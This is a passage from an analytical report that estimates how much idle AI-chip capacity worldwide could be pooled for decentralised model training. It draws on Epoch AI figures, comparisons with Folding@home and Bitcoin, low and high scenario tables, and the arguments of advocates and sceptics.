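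Folding@home's peak is nearly useless as a measure of idle AI chips because it shows how much home computer time people would give to medical research in a pandemic. Most of those computers would not count as accelerators in Epoch AI's stock, so the peak can't be expressed as a share of the 15.7 million.

Epoch AI's other comparison is with Bitcoin. Miners earn bitcoins by computing vast numbers of hashes, short codes derived from blocks of data, on machines built for that purpose. The mining company IREN told investors that it costs $30 million to add one exahash (10^18 hashes) per second. The figure breaks down as follows:

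> Machines: 1 million terahashes per second × $18.90 = $18.9 million
>
> Site and power supply: 15 megawatts × $750,000 = $11.3 million

The whole Bitcoin network ran at about 943 exahashes per second, so rebuilding it at IREN's costs would take about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. That would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4 used. New Carlisle's cost supports this conversion, since $30 billion would buy 600,000 H100-equivalents at the same price per chip.

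None of this hardware can train a model, since mining machines can only compute hashes. Bitcoin is good evidence of how much equipment strangers will buy when a network pays them to run it. But its miners bought machines to earn money, so a training network that grew the same way would mostly add new chips or outbid other customers for existing ones, and the idle chips in the world's data centres could stay idle.

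### Epoch AI's growth forecast

From these two comparisons, Epoch AI infers that the largest decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also became longer, these networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as in 2025.

The range depends on which network is the starting point. In the same article, Epoch AI puts Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second. Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times Templar's figure, and a frontier data centre is about 300 times larger than Templar, so the room for growth from Templar is closer to 3 to 300 times.

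The computation used in decentralised training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew fivefold a year. Frontier runs were still about 1,000 times larger in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but it doesn't expect them to hold that long. It writes that the fast growth could last three to six years, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures, because at 20-fold a year even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years. It concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade.

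### A low and a high estimate

Multiplying the factors in the formula for usable capacity at least gives an estimate for the right chips. However, nobody has measured all the factors on one fleet, so the values come from different sources, and some are guesses. The table applies them to the 15.7 million H100-equivalents of 2025.

| Factor | Low case | High case | Basis | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
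| Idle share | 7% | 47.8% | Low: Alibaba's unallocated chips. High: Ant Group's quiet services, with a 60-second wait | 6.8 |
| In long enough windows | 59% | 59% | Ant Group's released time in windows of an hour or more | 1 |
| Fits a node | 72% | 100% | Low: Alibaba, eight GPUs with 128 CPU cores. High: assumed | 1.4 |
| Lent | 1% | 30% | Both assumed | 30 |
| Training efficiency | one sixth | 90% | Low: Epoch AI's extrapolation to 10,000 nodes. High: assumed, a little under Google's scavenging result | 5.4 |
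| **Usable fraction** | **0.005%** | **7.6%** | | **about 1,500** |
| **Usable capacity** | **780** | **1.2 million** | H100-equivalents | |

At an MFU of 40%, the low-case pool could perform about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, roughly five times the total used to train Covenant-72B. The high-case pool could perform about 4 × 10^27, eight times the total for Grok 4. The low-case pool would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the high-case pool would need about six hours.

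Neither case is a strict limit. The low case uses two figures, 7% and 72%, that come from different pools of idle GPUs at Alibaba, and a matching figure for node size would probably lower it.

The low case's one sixth also comes from a different situation. It is based on Epoch AI's sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes, but the low case's pool of about 4,700 H100-equivalents would fill fewer than 600 eight-GPU servers. By the same rule, 600 nodes would need only about 3.5 times as much computation as a centralised run. But the experiments on small models found much worse penalties than the rule predicts, so one sixth is a reasonable guess for a scattered pool.

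A more serious problem with the high case is that it combines widespread lending by small owners with an efficiency that would require very large sites. Lending 30% of the suitable idle capacity is roughly equivalent to every owner outside the five largest lending all of theirs, if idle chips are spread in proportion to ownership. That would bring in 1.3 million H100-equivalents, much of it presumably in small clusters. But Google's near-perfect efficiency came from runs with at most 16 nodes, and dividing 1.3 million H100-equivalents among 16 nodes would put more than 80,000 in each. Only a few very large companies have sites of that size.

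The estimate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents also assumes that the borrower can use every make of chip. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest. A project whose software runs only on Nvidia hardware would get perhaps 700,000.

With the newer stock of 31 million and every other factor unchanged, the range becomes about 1,500 to 2.4 million, or from about 0.2% of New Carlisle's capacity to more than three times it. Both ends double, but that change is small compared with the 1,500-fold gap between them. The true increase may be smaller, because the idle shares come from earlier periods and rising demand has probably reduced them since.

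### How much depends on lending

The lending share accounts for a factor of 30 out of the 1,500, more than any other factor, and is the only one of the five for which neither value is based on a measurement. This table shows what the 2025 stock would supply at different lending shares, first with all the other factors low and then with all of them high.

| Share lent | Others low (H100-equivalents) | Others high (H100-equivalents) |
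|---|---|---|
| 1% | 780 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 400,000 |
| 30% | 23,000 | 1.2 million |
| 100% | 78,000 | 4.0 million |

Even if holders lent every suitable idle hour, the low values for the other factors would give only 78,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the largest site in 2025. With the high values, lending 7.5% of those hours would match that site. A good survey of holders would therefore help a great deal, but the other factors would still leave a 50-fold range in the total.

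Pooling even 1% would take 4,700 H100-equivalents, more than ten times what Covenant-72B had running at once, and Covenant-72B's chips were probably not idle. 1% could easily be too high as a forecast for the next year or two.

### Why the fraction is hard to pin down

The companies with the best data publish very little of it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) traced 460,904 Hopper GPUs to particular clusters. Nvidia had shipped about 4 million by October 2025, so only about one in nine can be located from public sources. Measuring how busy a chip is takes far more access than locating it. Cloud companies also have a commercial reason not to publish their idle hours, since customers could use the figures to argue for lower prices.

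The fleets in public data are not typical. The calculation's measured values for idle time, window length and node size all come from two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Ant Group, and Chinese companies own about 5% of the stock. Alibaba's data leave out pre-training of its largest models, and Ant Group's researchers chose services because they were lightly used. None of the five companies that own 71% of the stock has published a comparable record of its whole fleet.

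As a rough calculation, if the five largest owners had Alibaba's idle share of 7% and everyone else had Ant Group's 47.8%, about 19% of the world's capacity would be idle, and nearly three-quarters of that would belong to the smaller owners. If the two rates were swapped, about 36% would be idle, and nearly all of it would belong to the five largest. A pool of universities and small firms would therefore be promising in the first case but almost pointless in the second.

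Many of the best-known figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the result. Cast AI, which sells software for raising utilisation, and io.net, which runs a marketplace for GPU time, benefit when idle capacity looks plentiful, while chip makers benefit when chips look scarce. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). Both sets of figures may well be accurate for the customers they describe, but the companies have little reason to look for a representative sample.

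The factors are also likely to be correlated, which multiplying their averages ignores. Suppose half of all idle capacity comes in long windows, and holders would lend half of all idle capacity. If the two are unrelated, a quarter of the idle capacity is both long enough and on offer. If only holders with long windows lend, because a loan of several days is worth the paperwork, the figure is half. If holders with long windows return the machines or rent them out themselves, and only those with short gaps lend, it is zero.

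Finally, the usable fraction changes with the price that a borrower offers, and the price changes with the size of the pool. The high case is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything Anthropic used at the end of 2025, so a project of that size would be one of the world's largest compute customers. At 50 cents per H100-equivalent per hour it would pay about $16 million a day, and bidding for that much would raise the price. Higher prices might attract more lenders, but they would also attract competing borrowers and encourage holders to sell the time themselves. The usable fraction therefore ranges from very little at the cost of electricity to an unknown amount at the full rental price.

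That curve has probably been moving against borrowers, because rental prices rose steeply during 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing about 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain, partly because it doesn't account for model size. If it is even roughly right, companies will find paying work for more of the hours when their accelerators would otherwise be idle.

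New chips make it harder for training to compete with inference for idle hours. On an index that iXBT describes, one GB300 has eight times the H200's capacity for serving AI agents, but its advantage in 8-bit operations is much smaller. The eightfold figure is calculated from specifications, and a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 reached only about half its calculated throughput. Still, an inference company can probably afford to pay more for an idle hour on a new chip than one would expect from the chip's H100-equivalents.

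### The advocates' claims and the sceptics' reply

The boldest claims about the pool come from people building networks to use it. insideHPC reported Alex Cheema's claim that organisations' idle GPUs together have more capacity than the largest data centres. This is plausible as a statement about idle chips alone. Owners other than the five largest and the Chinese companies hold about 24% of the stock, or 3.8 million of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If 8% of that were idle, the idle capacity would equal that of the largest data centre of 2025. Some of these owners are large cloud companies rather than the small organisations Cheema described, but 8% is a modest idle share.

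Gensyn argues that if the trend in training computation continues, a single frontier run in 2030 will need about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the conventional approach will leave research to a handful of companies. It says that consumer hardware often does more computing per dollar than data-centre cards and that methods such as DiLoCo have made slow connections tolerable, so networks that pay contributors through cryptography could draw on all the world's devices. Gensyn writes that such networks often gather computing power "several orders of magnitude" beyond the largest planned training clusters.

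Epoch AI's conversion of Bitcoin into dollars contradicts that last claim. Hashes per second and AI operations per second are different quantities, and the money invested in Bitcoin, the largest such network, would buy roughly one gigawatt site, about the size of the largest cluster. That is a large sum for a network without an owner, but the network took well over a decade and large payments to miners to assemble.

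Sceptics accept that large-scale training over the internet is feasible but doubt that anyone can gather the chips. Epoch AI argues that frontier companies won't need the method because they can afford to build more efficient data centres, which leaves it to smaller groups with less money. Even where power is short, it expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can find one. Links between distant sites add points of failure, each extra site needs its own permits, and a single campus can run any training method, including those that need constant communication.

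Sceptics can also point to how fast companies are building. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the total stock takes nearly nine months to double at its recent rate. A pool that kept a constant share of the stock would therefore slowly shrink relative to the largest site. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Buyers took about 6 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter, more than twice the high-case estimate of the pool based on the newest stock figure.

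Ownership may matter less than it does now if a few users take up most of the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two start at 20% and their use grows a third faster than the world total each year, so they reach about 80% within five years. Both companies have enough research and training of their own to fill quiet hours, so much less would be left for outsiders, whoever owned the chips.

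Advocates' strongest reply is that a pool can be useful without matching frontier training runs. Epoch AI itself expects decentralised runs not to trail far behind, because chips and training methods keep improving, and thinks they could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist. Based on the latest stock figure, 1% of the high case would be 24,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days.
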